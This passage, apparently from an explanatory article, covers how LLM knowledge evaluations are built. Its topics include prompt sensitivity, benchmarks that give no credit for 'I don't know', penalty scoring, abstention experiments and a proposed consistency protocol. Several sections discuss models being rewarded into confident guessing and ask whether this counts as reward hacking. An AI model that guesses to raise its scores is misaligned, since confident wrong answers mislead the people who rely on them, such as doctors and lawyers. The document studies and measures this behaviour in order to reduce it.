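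Single methods were unstable too. The researchers asked Mistral-7B whether it needed more information, then repeated the test with extra spaces in the prompt. Of the questions flagged in either run, 62% were flagged in both. With one worked example added to the prompt, the overlap fell to 2%, probably because the model copied the example's answer, which was "No".

These were fairly old models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and newer ones may judge their own knowledge better. Still, a claim that a model "doesn't know" 30% of the facts depends on how the researchers tested it. An evaluation should state its method and repeat the test with a different prompt. It can also use the unfinished-passage test from WikiProfile, which checks whether the model can produce the fact instead of asking it to judge its own knowledge.

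### How grading rewards guessing

Evaluators also have to decide how to score "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 points and a response with hallucinations 5 or 6. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses.

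Kalai and colleagues propose a penalty for wrong answers, which the prompt should state. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%.

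In a later version of this work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5 mini with o4-mini on SimpleQA. They asked the questions once normally and once with an instruction to make a best guess. The table shows the results in percent.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini, ordinary prompt** | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
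| **o4-mini, ordinary prompt** | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| **GPT-5 mini, told to guess** | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| **o4-mini, told to guess** | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini scores higher than GPT-5 mini, but when both models have to guess, GPT-5 mini scores slightly higher. o4-mini's lead therefore came from answering more often. If each wrong answer lost 1 point, the ordinary answers would give GPT-5 mini an average score of −0.05 and o4-mini −0.56.

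The researchers also tested a simple safeguard that a developer looking only at accuracy would reject. They had four leading models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, but raised its score with a 1-point penalty for wrong answers from 0.43 to 0.52. The other three models showed the same pattern.

When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the two-answer method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the researchers changed the method there. The model could not decline and had to choose the better of its two answers.

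### Does the grading explain the guessing?

The argument is strongest for multiple-choice tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know" (2026)* points out that a blind guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average, while guessing on an open question helps only if the model has some idea of the answer. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 tries, so it scores almost nothing on average.

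It is also unclear how much of the guessing comes from the incentive. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both a lack of knowledge and a reward for answering as causes, but don't separate the two experimentally. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), training with a moderate reward for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss in performance, particularly in larger models. This shows that a reward can reduce guessing, but not that benchmark scores caused the guessing.

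Wei Xing argues in a ScienceAlert article that companies might keep models that guess even if the benchmarks changed, because users want confident answers to any question, and working out whether a model is certain enough takes more computation than guessing. Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be.

Stating the penalty may not change a model's behaviour as intended either. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 75%, adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by 0.8 points.

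Some of the models' decisions were also inconsistent with any fixed estimate of their own knowledge. A model that declines a question at a low threshold should also decline it at a higher one, because the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. Without the extra line, one version broke this rule on 40% of the questions.

The leading models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment did better because they declined more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the two-answer method, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" to every question. A test with a stated penalty therefore measures whether a model can act on its uncertainty, which is useful but different from measuring how many facts it can recall.

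### A protocol

These pieces fit together into one evaluation. The table shows what to ask about a single fact, using the fall of Constantinople.

| Questions | Example | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct question, four wordings, five samples each** | "In what year did Constantinople fall?" | 20 |
| **Direct question, with declining forbidden** | The same question, plus "Make your best guess." | 1 |
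| **Three related questions, facts withheld** | "Which came first, the fall of Constantinople or the storming of the Bastille?" | 3 |
| **The same three, facts supplied** | The same question after a list of the dates | 3 |

That makes 27 answers for each fact. Repeating the test with no thinking, a little thinking and a lot of thinking brings the total to 81 per fact, or 81,000 for 1,000 facts. The cost isn't prohibitive for an organization that relies on the results. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 on their main experiment, which put 4,326 questions to four reasoning models under several scoring rules.

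Each question needs its own chat so that the model can't see its earlier answers. The prompt should also use the same wording at every thinking length to tell the model that it may decline to answer, since Moon's experiment shows how much one line in a prompt can change the results.

The 20 direct answers give two measures of consistency. Repeat consistency is the share of matching pairs among answers to the same wording, and paraphrase consistency is the share among answers to different wordings. If both are 70%, rewording the question adds little to the variation already present when the same wording is repeated. If repeat consistency is 95% and paraphrase consistency is 60%, changes in wording cause most of the inconsistency. The evaluation should count pairs that include an "I don't know" separately, because otherwise a model that never answered would score as perfectly consistent.

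The related questions test logical consistency. With three events, two of the eight possible sets of answers form a loop, which is a contradiction. Guessing at random would therefore avoid a contradiction 75% of the time, so a score of 80% is poor.

The direct questions are used to measure accuracy, the hallucination rate and the abstention rate. The sorting by Ganesh and colleagues then needs a fourth group for questions that the model reliably declines. Answers given when the model is not allowed to decline show how much of a difference in accuracy comes from willingness to answer. Comparing answers to the related questions with and without supplied facts shows how many errors occur because the model lacks the facts or can't retrieve them, and how many remain when it only has to reason.

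A calibration score, which compares a model's stated confidence with its accuracy, can't replace these figures. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

The grading needs checking too. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that an answer that doesn't match the key may still be right, because the key may lack a valid alternative. On a random sample of 240 replies in Moon's study, a language-model grader agreed with human-checked labels 97.1% of the time, compared with 83.8% for a text-matching program. Grading errors matter more here than in an ordinary benchmark, because a grader that treats "1453" and "in May 1453" as different answers will make a consistent model look inconsistent.

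The margin of error should depend on the number of facts, not the number of answers. Even 81 answers about Constantinople give little evidence of what the model knows about medicine. At 60% accuracy, the margin is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 facts and 7 for 200.

### Two models with the same accuracy

The table shows invented results, in percentages, for two hypothetical models, A and B, under this protocol. Unless otherwise noted, the models reason briefly and the prompt supplies no facts. To keep the arithmetic simple, "stable" here means that all 20 answers agree.

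| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 60 | 60 |
| **Wrong** | 34 | 34 |
| **Declined** | 6 | 6 |
| **Stable and right** | 54 | 34 |
| **Stable and wrong** | 28 | 4 |
| **Always declined** | 6 | 6 |
| **Unstable** | 12 | 56 |
| **Repeat consistency** | 95 | 72 |
| **Paraphrase consistency** | 92 | 62 |
| **Related answers without a contradiction** | 98 | 82 |
| **Related answers right, facts withheld → supplied** | 78 → 97 | 74 → 96 |
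| **Accuracy with no thinking → short → long** | 59 → 60 → 60 | 41 → 60 → 61 |
| **Facts encoded** (unfinished-passage test) | 64 | 91 |

An ordinary benchmark would give the models the same score, and so would one that reported right, wrong and declined answers separately.

A scores better than B on every measure of consistency, but its consistency is almost no evidence that an answer is right. A always gives the same answer on 82% of the questions, and it is right on 66% of those (54 out of 82), compared with 64% of all the questions it attempts. B gives a stable answer to only 38% of the questions, but it is right on 89% of those (34 out of 38).

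Suppose both models decline every question on which their answers vary. If wrong answers carry no penalty, A scores 54 points per 100 questions and B scores 34. If each wrong answer loses 3 points, A, with 28 wrong answers, scores 54 − 3 × 28 = −30, and B, with 4, scores 34 − 3 × 4 = 22. A is therefore the better choice for a pub quiz, where wrong answers lose no points, and B is better for any job in which a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer.

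### What the profiles mean in medicine and law

Neither model should give medical or legal advice unchecked, since each gets a third of the questions wrong, but they would fail in different ways. If A wrongly treats a drug as safe in pregnancy, every doctor who asks will get the same bad advice, so the mistake would affect many patients. A doctor who asks again to be sure will become more confident in the wrong answer.

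B's mistakes would be more scattered. Two lawyers who ask about the same filing deadline might get different dates. If they compare answers, they will at least see that something is wrong, but a lawyer who asks only once won't. Ganesh and colleagues also mention the risk of cherry-picking, where someone keeps rewording a question until the model gives the answer they want.

The remedies differ as well. Both models get nearly all the related questions right when the prompt supplies the facts, so neither has much trouble with this kind of reasoning. If they still failed with the facts supplied, they would need better reasoning or a tool such as a calculator, and a search engine wouldn't help much. A has encoded only 64% of the facts, and thinking adds almost nothing, so it needs an outside source, most obviously a search tool. Extra thinking may become useful again once the model can look things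 up. If search isn't available, a second model can catch some of A's stable errors, though not a misconception that both models share.

B has encoded 91% of the facts but recalls them unreliably. Thinking already raises its accuracy from 41% to 60%, and longer thinking adds only one more point, so training for better recall looks more promising than a larger token budget. Until B is trained this way, it can answer each question several times and decline when the answers disagree. This would leave 62% of the questions unanswered, so a lawyer would still have to look up most of the answers. Search would help B too, especially with facts it can't recall reliably.

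Anyone who adds search to a model should run the whole protocol again. When Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia, the models gave stable, correct answers to many more questions, but some stable errors turned into unstable answers. Different wordings of a question often retrieved different documents, which changed the answers. A hospital that gave model A a search tool might find that it made fewer mistakes but no longer gave the same answer to two doctors who worded the same question differently.
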